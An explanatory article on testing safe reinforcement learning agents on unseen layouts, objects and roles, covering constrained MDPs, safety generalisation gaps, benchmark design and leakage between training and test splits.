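# Testing safe reinforcement learning on unseen objects and goals

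## Safe reinforcement learning and why it needs unseen test cases

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep the harm it causes below a limit. Researchers want it for robots, vehicles, power grids and medical dosing, where a program that maximizes only reward could break things or injure people.

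The program is called the agent. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. At each step, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return.

A household robot is trained to fetch whatever object a person names. In a room with a mug, a kitchen knife, a glass vase and some books, someone asks for the mug, and the robot earns a reward of 10 for handing it over. The reward includes no penalty for breaking things, so the robot may knock the vase off the table if the vase is in the shortest path to the mug. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a cleaning robot with a television in its best route.

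### Reward, cost and budget

The usual remedy is a second number. The environment records a cost, separate from the reward, whenever the agent does something unsafe. In the simplest scheme the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe act in it and 0 for any other step. The designer then picks a cost budget, the largest expected total cost per episode that the agent may run up. A decision problem of this form goes by the name of constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and its objective reads:

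$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one episode played out under it, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $d$ is the cost budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within $d$. The formalism goes back at least to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed it as the field's standard in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem this way.

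Because the limit applies to an average, a robot can meet it and still do a lot of harm in rare episodes. If the limit is 1, a robot that does no harm in 99 episodes and does harm on 80 steps of the hundredth still complies, because its average is 0.8 per episode. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a set level.

Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out before training how safe a robot will become if it loses, say, 5 points of reward for every vase it breaks. If the penalty is too small, the robot keeps breaking vases, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Yang and colleagues add that large negative rewards can destabilise training and leave an agent that refuses to move. A budget lets the designer state the limit directly, and a robot that is already safe enough gains nothing by becoming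 more timid.

Lowering cost also tends to lower return. Ray and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, PPO, on 18 simulated tasks without regard to cost, then scaled the results so that its average return and its average cost above the budget both equaled 1. On that scale, a version of PPO with the constraint built in cut the excess cost to 0.026, but its return fell to 0.24.

Ray and colleagues gave another argument for separating costs from rewards, conjecturing that cost functions would carry over between tasks better than reward functions. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, whereas a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They also addressed a standing criticism of the approach, that someone still has to write the cost function and a wrong one makes the agent unsafe. They answered that methods for learning rewards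 from human data can also learn costs. That seems right, though a learned cost function may still be wrong about objects missing from the data.

### Contexts and the roles of objects

The formula averages over episodes, so a claim that an agent stays within budget applies only to the set of episodes that were averaged. An episode's context is everything that is set at the start, stays fixed until the end, and varies between episodes. For the fetching robot, the context is the layout of the room, the objects in it and the object the person names. The physics and the robot's body are the same in every episode.

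*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds its account on this idea, which it calls a contextual Markov decision process. The survey also shortens this term to CMDP, but from here on CMDP always means a constrained Markov decision process. In a video game, the context may be just the seed number from which the program generates a level. In medicine, it is the patient, since two people can respond differently to the same dose.

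A held-out split reserves some contexts for testing and excludes them from training. These contexts may differ slightly from the training contexts, such as by putting familiar objects in new places, or greatly, such as by including kinds of objects the agent has never encountered. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training in the held-out contexts and no feedback it can learn from.

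Each object in a context has a role. The goal object is the object the agent earns reward for reaching, fetching or moving. A hazard is an object or region the agent incurs cost for touching, entering or misusing. Any other object is a background object, which many papers call a distractor. When the person asks for the mug, the mug is the goal object, the knife and the vase are hazards, and the books are background objects.

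An object's role can change from one episode to the next. If the next request is for the knife, the knife becomes the goal object and the mug becomes part of the background. The knife may also have two roles at once, bringing reward on delivery and cost if the robot carries it blade outwards. Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks built by Ray and colleagues, contains fragile vases that incur cost in some tasks but not in others. Yang and colleagues go further and sample a new written rule for every episode, so water may be forbidden in one and harmless in the next.

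An object is a hazard if contact with it counts against the robot, even if a paper labels it something else. For example, *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms in cluttered scenes, fills its tables with objects it calls "distractors" but counts unsafe contact with them.

The robot's problem is therefore harder than learning a list of dangerous things. A policy that has only learned to avoid knives will fail when someone asks for one.

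### Scoring well from memory

Suppose an evaluator tests the robot in the same ten rooms where it trained. The robot could earn full reward at zero cost by recognising each room from its wallpaper and replaying a route (two metres forward, left, reach) that happens to miss the vase. Its policy need not detect vases at all, and if someone moved the vase half a metre into the route, the robot would drive through it. In the original ten rooms, it would score the same as a robot that watches for vases and steers round them, so testing there cannot distinguish the two.

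In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes that contained objects to collect and objects to avoid. At every training-set size, the best agents reached the optimal reward on their training mazes, but their rewards on new mazes varied widely, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half in each training maze, so that an object's appearance gave no clue whether it was good or bad. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the best possible score on those mazes, which they could only have done by memorising which objects to avoid in each one.

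Zhang and colleagues describe a search method called Brute, which builds a sequence of moves without even looking at the screen and at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Evaluators had tried to expose such tricks by adding randomness, such as random starting points or moves that sometimes repeat, but in the maze experiments this did not reliably reveal the overfitting.

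More training scenes help, but an agent may need thousands. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) generated levels of a simple platform game and kept separate ones for testing. They found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticed some at 16,000. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes agents that trained on a single level and came close to the maximum score there, but often did worse than a random policy on other levels. Safety Gym redraws the layout every episode to prevent agents from memorising routes, but its designers did not set any layouts aside for testing.

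That work is old, but larger models trained on more data can still have the same problem. Today's closest equivalent to the fetching robot's controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. When they moved the objects further, two of the three models they tested dropped to zero success, and the third tolerated only slightly larger shifts. They also removed a bottle of salad dressing and then told a model to put the dressing in a basket, and the arm went through the grasping motion where the bottle had been.

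*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests a changed request, which is even closer to the household case. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the robot still went for the original one in nearly every run.

Some models hold up better when objects move. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), random object positions lowered the success rate of a model called π0 only from 87% to 85% at cleaning a dish, though they cut another policy, ACT, from 22% to 3% on a bag-unzipping task. π0 is also one of the two models that fell to zero in the LIBERO-PRO tests, on different tasks, so how much a policy relies on memory probably depends a good deal on the task and on its training data. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) find that current models often cope with changes that leave the right action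 the same and fail when a change calls for a different action. Their own training method raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 36% to 59% when objects swapped places, a real gain but still far below 90%.

These robot results are limited because the models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations and LIBERO scores only task success. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), policies rank differently by safety than by success. A fall in success on new scenes therefore does not show how safety cost changes, so cost must be measured separately.

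### The safety generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues define the ordinary generalisation gap as the return on training contexts minus the return on test contexts. The safety generalisation gap does the same for cost, with the order reversed so that a positive number is again bad news. Write $X_{\text{train}}$ for the training contexts and $X_{\text{test}}$ for the held-out ones:

$$\Delta_R = J_R(\pi; X_{\text{train}}) - J_R(\pi; X_{\text{test}}),\qquad \Delta_C = J_C(\pi; X_{\text{test}}) - J_C(\pi; X_{\text{train}})$$

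An evaluator can also use the violation rate, the share of episodes with any violation, instead of the average cost. The two gaps need not increase or decrease together. The table gives invented numbers for three fetching robots under a budget of 1.

| Robot | Return, training | Return, held-out | Return gap | Cost, training | Cost, held-out | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
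| B | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

Robot A can find a mug in any room. The vases in its training rooms always stood on low tables, so it learned to avoid low tables. In the held-out rooms the vases are on the floor, where this habit doesn't protect them. Judged only by its return, the robot would seem to have generalised almost perfectly. Robot B gets lost in a new room and hardly moves, so it breaks nothing. Robot C is equally careless in training and held-out rooms, so its safety gap, the difference in safety between the two, is close to zero.

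*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a case similar to Robot B. On a simulated racing task, agents trained with the constrained version of PPO had a return of about 40 in training and about 0.10 on held-out maps. Their catastrophe rate on those maps was just 2%, because they barely drove forward. The held-out results come from two training runs with 20 test episodes each, but such a large drop in return is hard to attribute to chance.

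Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured a safety gap for eight algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Their standards were blood glucose within the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the patient they had trained on, but all seven missed both on unseen patients, where the time in range fell to between 74% and 78%. The eighth, PCPO, behaved like Robot C. Its risk index was about 20 on both the training patient and unseen patients, so it had almost no gap but was by far the most dangerous. Each policy had trained on a single patient, and training on a wider range of patients might well have narrowed the gaps. Kwon and colleagues scored clinical outcomes instead of logged reward and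 cost, so we cannot tell from their figures whether any algorithm behaved like Robot A.

Kirk and colleagues advise using the ordinary gap only alongside performance on the test contexts, and Robot C shows why the same applies to safety. They also warn that the test contexts may be harder or easier than the training ones. If the held-out rooms contain twice as many vases as the training rooms, even a robot that recognises every vase will probably bump into more of them, which will widen its safety gap.

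## What can be held out, from new layouts to new categories

The size of a safety generalisation gap depends on what the evaluator kept out of training. A robot may avoid a familiar vase wherever the vase is placed, but still mishandle a bottle of drain cleaner because its training included no chemicals.

### Five kinds of novelty

A new layout puts familiar objects where they never stood during training. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions, divided the table into left and right halves. The objects the arm had to move always started in one half during training and in the other at test time.

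A new instance is another example of a known category, such as a sixth model of kitchen knife after training with five. The MESA project page shows policies that trained with a red bell pepper and then had trouble finding a green one, and some took a mango instead.

A new combination consists of features or objects that each appeared in training, but never together. For example, a robot that handled red mugs and blue vases in training might be tested on a red vase.

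A category is new if none of its members appear anywhere in training. For knives to be new at test time, the training rooms can't contain any knives, whether as goals, hazards or part of the background.

A familiar object has a new role when it matters to a task in a way it didn't during training. If knives were always hazards in training, a request for the knife gives it a new role. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a power strip lying below a plant on a windowsill. Moving the power strip away is harmless, but watering the plant could spill water onto it. A robot that has only ever tidied power strips away has not encountered this danger, even though it has handled the object.

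The borders between these kinds depend on the evaluator's list of categories. A bread knife is a new instance if the list has one entry for all knives, but a new category if it lists table knives and bread knives separately. The green pepper is a new instance, and also a new combination if the robot has seen other green things. An evaluator who reports results on "new categories" therefore has to publish the list.

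Some benchmarks also hold out whole tasks. *Learning Part-Aware Dense 3D Feature Field for Generalizable Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) describes PartInstruct as having separate test sets for new positions, new instances, new combinations of object parts, new kinds of task and new object categories. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, the policy that did best on unseen tasks succeeded 80.2% of the time on training tasks and 25.2% of the time on unseen ones. An evaluator who changes the task and the object at once can't tell which change caused the failures.

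### Ordered and unordered axes

Kirk and colleagues place these differences in a formal scheme. They treat a context as a point in a space with one axis for each thing that varies. An axis is ordered if its values have a natural order, like friction, position or the number of vases in the room. It is unordered if the values are just a set, like colour schemes or object categories. (The survey's own words are "ordinal" and "cardinal".)

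Write a test context as $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and let $V_i$ be the set of values that axis $i$ took during training. A context that never occurred in training can then differ from the training contexts in three ways:

- Unseen combination: every $x_i$ is in $V_i$, but the values never occurred together.
- Interpolation: some $x_i$ on an ordered axis is missing from $V_i$ but lies between values that are in it.
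- Extrapolation: some $x_i$ lies beyond the range of $V_i$, or is missing from $V_i$ on an unordered axis.

On an unordered axis, a missing value always means extrapolation, because nothing lies between a mug and a knife.

Kirk and colleagues give an example with two ordered axes. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is an unseen combination, and a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. They also describe unseen combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all), but this doesn't fit their example. The training contexts form an L, whose hull is a triangle, and the point where both values are 0.5 lies outside it. The definition by values is the useful one here,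 since object categories have no geometry.

The survey ranks these tests by difficulty. Interpolation on an ordered axis is probably the easiest, followed by unseen combinations involving an unordered axis, then extrapolation on an ordered axis. Extrapolation on an unordered axis is the hardest. A test also gets harder as more axes fall outside the training range at once, and easier if training covered a wider range.

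The ranking, which follows earlier work by Ke and colleagues, comes from an argument, not an experiment. Standard reinforcement learning gives a policy no basis for acting correctly on a value absent from training, so success has to come from prior knowledge, assumptions built into the method, or adaptation during the test. This seems right for hazards, since a robot trained not to touch knives and vases learns nothing from that about drain cleaner.

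| Kind of novelty | In training | At test time | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | Vase on low tables | Same vase on the floor | Interpolation or extrapolation on ordered axes |
| New instance | Five knives | A sixth knife | Extrapolation if the axis lists models by name, often interpolation if it measures size and shape |
| New combination | Red mugs, blue vases | A red vase | Unseen combination |
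| New category | No chemicals | Drain cleaner | Extrapolation on an unordered axis |
| New role | Knife always a hazard | A request for the knife | Unseen combination of object and role |

This scheme's ranking probably understates how hard new roles are. It treats a new role as a mild change because the robot has already encountered the knife and learned to fetch things. But the right action toward the knife reverses, and Chen, Hou and colleagues saw robot models fail on that kind of change. If the training instructions never included the word "knife", the word is also new and the test becomes extrapolation.

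### Orange ducks and unseen categories

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from a DeepMind group, includes a clean test of an unseen combination. The agents lived in a simulated playroom full of toys and learned by imitating about 610,000 recorded episodes in which one person gave an instruction and another carried it out. The group removed orange ducks, which appeared in about 23,000 episodes (roughly 4%), from both the recordings and the playroom. Ducks of other colours and other orange objects stayed in, so the agent could still learn "orange" and "duck" separately.

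The test reintroduced the orange ducks. When the instruction was to lift one, the room always contained a duck of another colour too, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring the word "orange" and going to the only duck in sight. The group concludes more generally that its agents' abilities extend beyond the literal experiences in the recordings. However, the test covers only one colour and one toy, and the agents had hundreds of thousands of episodes from which to learn that colour and shape vary separately.

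Networks trained on less varied data can fail the same kind of test. In *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation* (2021), networks learned language from simulated scenes of objects and actions. In the simplest setting, they reached about 95% accuracy on both training and validation data but 0% on unseen combinations, a failure that the ordinary validation set did not reveal. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when the researchers added more objects to the training set, and also when different objects shared colours. A network that has seen red on only one object has no way to tell the colour from the object.

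MESA lets researchers compare several kinds of novelty using the same models. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned existing robot models on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks and ran each model 50 times on every test task. The table gives single-arm success rates, in percent, for three of these models. GR00T-N1.6 is a robot model from NVIDIA.

| Test | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T-N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks with new background objects | 62.8 | 43.1 | 25.0 |
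| New positions | 68.6 | 42.2 | 23.2 |
| New instances | 55.4 | 34.0 | 22.7 |
| New combinations of known subtasks | 46.7 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| New categories | 26.4 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

Performance fell most on new categories for all three, as expected from the survey's ranking. But the rows contain different tasks, which is why π0.5 seems to improve when objects are in new positions. On the ten position tasks, Wilcox and colleagues found that π0.5 fell from 73.0% with familiar positions to 68.6% with new ones. On the twenty instance tasks, it fell from 65.6% with familiar instances to 55.4% with new ones. The category tasks have no matching versions with familiar categories, so some of the drop from 62.8% to 26.4% may come from harder tasks.

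A second measure suggests that most of it doesn't. Every scene in MESA contains other objects with which the arm could complete a different task, such as putting an apple in the basket when the instruction names an orange. If $S$ is the rate at which the arm completes the right task and $D$ the rate at which it completes a wrong one, the language following rate is

$$L=\frac{S}{S+D}$$

For π0.5 this rate was 87.6% on the training tasks and 44.1% on new categories. When the arm completed an action with unfamiliar objects around, it was usually the wrong action, because the model had the motor skill but picked the wrong object.

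*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes the same failure in a different model. The researchers used a video generator to predict how a robot policy would behave under various changes. Real trials confirmed their prediction that changing the object would hurt performance more than changing the background or adding distractors. In the generated videos, a policy that had to handle an unfamiliar object often moved toward a more familiar one instead. Neither study records cost, but this mistake would be dangerous if the familiar object were a knife.

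More variety in training doesn't always help. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations from each of 736 further tasks, none of which overlapped with the test settings. On new categories, π0 fell from 11.6% to 8.7% and π0.5 from 26.4% to 23.0%. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the models trained less on each example, and longer training might have changed the result. Still, adding objects at random seems to be a weak way to improve performance on unseen categories.

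### Crossing goals with hazards

A safety test has at least two things that can be new, the goal object and the hazard. An evaluator can separate their effects by crossing them. Take ten categories of goal object and ten of hazard, with no category on both lists, and let each episode contain one of each. Training uses eight goals and eight hazards. The 100 possible pairs then fall into four cells:

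| | 8 familiar hazards | 2 new hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 familiar goals | 64 pairs | 16 pairs |
| 2 new goals | 16 pairs | 4 pairs |

All four cells should use new layouts, so that the effect of layout is about the same in each and cancels out when they are compared. The 64 familiar pairs then give the baseline rate of harm in a new room where everything else is familiar. When only the hazard is new, the robot can still recognise what it has to fetch, so any extra harm comes from failing to recognise or avoid the danger. When only the goal is new, the hazard is familiar, but the robot may wander while searching for the goal or grab the hazard by mistake. Yang and colleagues' HazardWorld tasks belong mostly in this cell, while LIBERO-Safety, a robot-arm benchmark with graded difficulty levels, is more relevant to new hazards.

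The four pairs in which the goal and the hazard are both new are the only ones where the robot might pick the hazard because it can't tell which object is which. If someone asks for a whisk and the robot has never seen a whisk or a bottle of drain cleaner, it has to guess which one is the whisk. It wouldn't have to guess if the goal were a mug, which it would recognise, or if the hazard were a knife, which it could rule out.

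Suppose two robots have the following violation rates. The numbers are invented.

| Pairs | Number | Robot D | Robot E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 64 | 5% | 5% |
| Only the hazard new | 16 | 60% | 5% |
| Only the goal new | 16 | 5% | 60% |
| Both new | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Average over the 36 pairs with anything new | 36 | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Reporting a single "unseen" score of 35.6% for both robots hides the difference between them. Robot D doesn't recognise new hazards and probably needs to train with a wider range of them. Robot E avoids new hazards well, but when given an unfamiliar request it rummages along the shelves and breaks things. Training with more hazards would not help it. Averaging over all 100 pairs is even more misleading, because the 64 familiar pairs pull both scores down to 16%.

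Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found this kind of masking in language models. They trained five models, each on maths problems of one difficulty level. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly the same, but their scores on the hard problems differed widely.

The crossed design also shows whether two novelties make each other worse. With $V$ for the violation rate, the goal as first subscript and the hazard as second, the interaction is

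$$I=V_{\text{new, new}}-V_{\text{new, familiar}}-V_{\text{familiar, new}}+V_{\text{familiar, familiar}}$$

For Robot D, $I$ is 60 − 5 − 60 + 5 = 0, and it is also 0 for Robot E. Each robot is weak against one kind of novelty, and adding the other kind has no further effect. A robot that confuses whisks with drain cleaner would have a positive $I$.

The design's weakness is that it has few new categories. Even ten thousand episodes with a new goal and a new hazard would cover only two goals and two hazards, and if one of those hazards looks like a training hazard, the result will overstate how well the robot handles new ones. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can divide the ten goals and the ten hazards into five pairs each, then train the robot from scratch five times, holding out a different pair of goals and a different pair of hazards each time. Every category is then new once. Testing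 all 100 goal-hazard combinations with both members new takes 25 training runs, which may be practical in a gridworld but is unlikely to be for a large robot model.

The familiar cell can also test new combinations. If each of the eight training goals is paired with only six of the eight training hazards, training covers 48 pairs and leaves 16 in which the robot has seen both objects but never together. This works like the orange-duck test, with a goal and a hazard in place of a colour and a shape.

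### How a split fails

Training data can leak into the test set even when the split looks sound. In the simplest case, the training and test scripts both generate rooms from random seeds starting at 0, so the first "new" rooms are training rooms.

Different seeds can produce the same room. A 5-by-5 grid with a mug and a knife on separate squares, and a robot that always starts in the same spot, has 25 × 24 = 600 possible layouts. Training on 10,000 random seeds will almost certainly produce all of them, so any held-out seed would give a room the robot has already seen.

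Kirk and colleagues object more broadly to splitting by seed. A seed fixes the layout, the objects and everything else at once, so the evaluator can't tell which of them is new. If an agent succeeds on a few held-out seeds after training on all the rest, that shows little more than that it hasn't memorised individual levels. They recommend environments in which a generator fills in the details while the evaluator controls the factors under study. For the fetching robot, the generator could scatter the furniture while the evaluator decides which rooms may contain a knife.

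Near-duplicates are harder to catch, because two scenes can differ in every pixel and still pose the same problem. Choi and colleagues checked for them with unusual care when testing EMBGuard, a safety filter that takes an image of a scene and a proposed action and predicts whether the action is dangerous. Its training set, EMBHazard, has 15,100 image-action pairs, and nearly all the images are synthetic household scenes. One test set has 563 held-out samples from the same generator. The other, EMBGuardTest, has 329 samples with real photographs that the researchers arranged and labelled themselves.

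They compared the test sets with the training data in three ways. First, a language model listed the objects in each hazard description. About 20% of the objects in the held-out set and 17% of those in EMBGuardTest never appeared in training, while another 46% and 45%, respectively, appeared one to ten times. Since about four in five test objects had been named in training, scores on these sets mostly don't measure performance on new categories.

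Actions were compared with the object replaced by a blank, so that "pick up the phone" became "pick up [object]". In the held-out set, 52.9% of these templates exactly matched a training template, compared with 30.4% in EMBGuardTest. Including near matches raised the figures to 95.7% and 88.6%.

The last comparison dealt with hazard patterns, meaning the dangerous arrangement and the action together. Choi and colleagues turned each written description into a list of numbers, $e(x)$, with a program that gives similar lists to sentences of similar meaning. For each test sample they then found the closest training sample:

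$$s(x)=\max_{y\,\in\,\text{training}}\cos\big(e(x),e(y)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The overlap is the share of test samples whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

| Threshold | Held-out set | EMBGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 93.1% | 90.2% |
| 0.70 | 65.7% | 54.9% |
| 0.75 | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| 0.80 | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| 0.85 | 10.2% | 9.0% |

Choi and colleagues use the strictest threshold and conclude that the vast majority of test scenarios contain new hazard patterns. At 0.60, the same data could support the opposite conclusion. The numbers alone can't establish the threshold at which two hazards count as "the same"; people would have to compare pairs of descriptions to decide. The audit is still much better than a bare statement that the sets don't overlap, because readers can see how the conclusion changes with the threshold.

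The test scores also show why evaluations need to separate novelty from difficulty. The larger EMBGuard model judged danger correctly in 71.2% of the held-out samples but only 54.3% of EMBGuardTest, a drop of 17 points. Unfamiliar hazards are unlikely to explain the drop, because the hazard overlap is similar for both sets. GPT-5.1, which had no training on EMBHazard, also fell, from 69.1% to 55.8%, so most of the 17-point drop is probably because EMBGuardTest is harder. Running a reference model that has trained on neither set is a simple way to check this.

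Chen and colleagues propose another check, which is to train a second model directly on the test set. If $P_{\text{test}}$ is that model's test score and $P_{\text{train}}$ the score of the model with ordinary training, their measure is

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a language model scored 91.7% after reinforcement learning on the training questions and 91.9% after reinforcement learning on the test questions. Not having seen the test questions therefore can't have lowered the first score much. For the fetching robot, the evaluator would train a second robot in the held-out rooms and compare the two robots' violation rates. A tiny difference wouldn't show whether the held-out rooms repeat the training rooms or the robot has learned a general rule.

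### Objects the model met elsewhere

All of these checks compare the test with training data that the evaluator controls, but a pretrained model has also been trained on other data, often including much of the public web. Wilcox and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model with no MESA training, on the two-armed version of their benchmark. It moved the arms by issuing commands, and succeeded 41.2% of the time on the standard tasks and 52.4% on tasks with "new" categories. The fine-tuned π0.5 scored 68.7% and 18.6% on the same two sets.

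The higher score on new categories may come from an easier mix of tasks, and GPT-6.1-Sol had only ten attempts at each. But the lack of any drop makes sense. The benchmark separates seen from unseen categories according to MESA's training data, which GPT-6.1-Sol never trained on. Its own training data presumably already included text and pictures of all these household objects.

A robot won't necessarily use what its model learned about an object in earlier training. The fine-tuned models also started from networks trained on large collections of images and text, yet their performance still dropped sharply. GR00T-N1.6 did best among them on new categories with two arms, at 26.1%. Its designers keep the vision and language component frozen during fine-tuning, and Wilcox and colleagues suspect that this preserves knowledge the other models lose.

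Large robot datasets pose the same problem. Wilcox and colleagues avoided DROID, a big collection of real robot recordings, partly because it is so hard to tell what the dataset covers that an evaluator can hardly guarantee a given object is missing from it.

Suppose a pretrained robot avoids drain cleaner although its safety training included only knives and vases. It may have learned something general about danger from that training, or it may have already known about drain cleaner from pretraining. The household is equally safe either way, but only the general lesson would help with a hazard that the web barely covers, such as a laboratory prototype.

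An evaluator can test the same model in the same rooms before its safety training. If it already avoids the bottle, the safety training didn't cause that behavior. The evaluator can also use invented objects, provided they share something with the training hazards. If every spiky object in training incurred cost, a made-up spiky shape is a fair test, but a smooth grey lump that incurs cost is not, because nothing in training would help a robot recognize it as a hazard.

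## Familiar hazards in unseen layouts

A new layout is the mildest test of safety generalisation because every object and rule stays the same as in training, but agents can still fail it.

### One board in training, another at test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides an early example. A gridworld is a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. In the paper's lava world, the agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal. It earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent always trains on the same board and is then tested with the bridge one square higher or lower.

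Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training board. If the agent had practised on many versions, the test board would be one more of the same kind, and passing would take little generalisation. They say the agent can pass either by checking where the lava is at every step and steering round it, or by learning a route that stays as far as possible from the training board's lava, so that a small shift in the lava's position does no harm. The fetching robot could likewise watch for vases or keep to the middle of a wide aisle.

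Two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps each and then averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the test boards. The agents behaved erratically, for example running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for the whole episode. Their input listed the contents of every square, so they had the information they needed. But replaying one route was enough to get the maximum return in training, so they had no incentive to use that information.

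These averages don't measure how often the agents entered the lava. An agent that bumps harmlessly into a wall for 100 steps scores −100. In a later version of the task, the penalty for entering the lava is 51 points. If the original used the same penalty, an agent that walked straight into the lava would score around −55, much better than the agent at the wall, even though its failure was fatal.

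That later version comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which gave the task to language models as a grid of text characters. The prompts listed the possible moves and the agent's symbol but left out the goal, the reward and the lava. The best possible return was about 40. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the best of the four models, averaged −6.5. If a success scores about 40 and a failure about −55, GPT-5-mini reached the goal in roughly a fifth of its episodes and the Qwen model in about half.

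These models had no training on the task, so they had not memorised a route. GPT-5-mini worked out that the letter L meant lava. In one failed episode, it walked along below the lava, miscounted the columns, concluded that it had reached the clear gap, and moved up into a lava square. So an agent can know what a hazard is and still misjudge where it is, though stronger models may well count better.

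Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on the task with reinforcement learning. Before training, these models averaged between −52 and −60. Their scores then rose steadily, and the validation scores rose with them. But Çağatan and Zhao don't report whether the validation boards were absent from training, so the models may have learned only those particular boards.

### From one layout to a thousand

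Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, did keep the two sets separate. They also varied the number of training layouts from 1 to 1,000, covering the range between the lava world's single board and the thousands of mazes Zhang and colleagues used.

Each layout was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with no points. The same random process generated the training and test layouts, and no layout appeared in both sets. The test was zero-shot.

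Kenton and colleagues measured how often the agent reached the goal separately from how often it touched the lava, each as a share of layouts. They called touching the lava a catastrophe and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure, so an agent that stalls in a new room until its time is up doesn't count as dangerous.

Their baseline was a DQN, a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent can expect after each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, the DQN walked into lava on some test layouts. In a workshop version of the paper, Kenton and colleagues describe its performance on those 1,000 layouts as near optimal, and they plot test catastrophes on a scale marked up to 9%. Catastrophes therefore probably occurred in a small share of episodes. That can still matter. A household robot that fetched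 ten things a day and did damage 3% of the time would cause about nine accidents a month.

In one version of the task the agent saw the whole grid, and in the other it saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. Seeing the whole grid helped it reach the goal on new layouts, but the catastrophe rates were similar in both versions. That makes sense, because a 3-by-3 view includes every square the agent could step onto next. The agents that died probably had the lava in view and misjudged the move.

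### Averaging and blocking

One remedy was to train nine DQNs separately, each from a different random start, and average their estimates. If $Q^{(i)}(s,a)$ is network $i$'s estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}Q^{(i)}(s,a)$$

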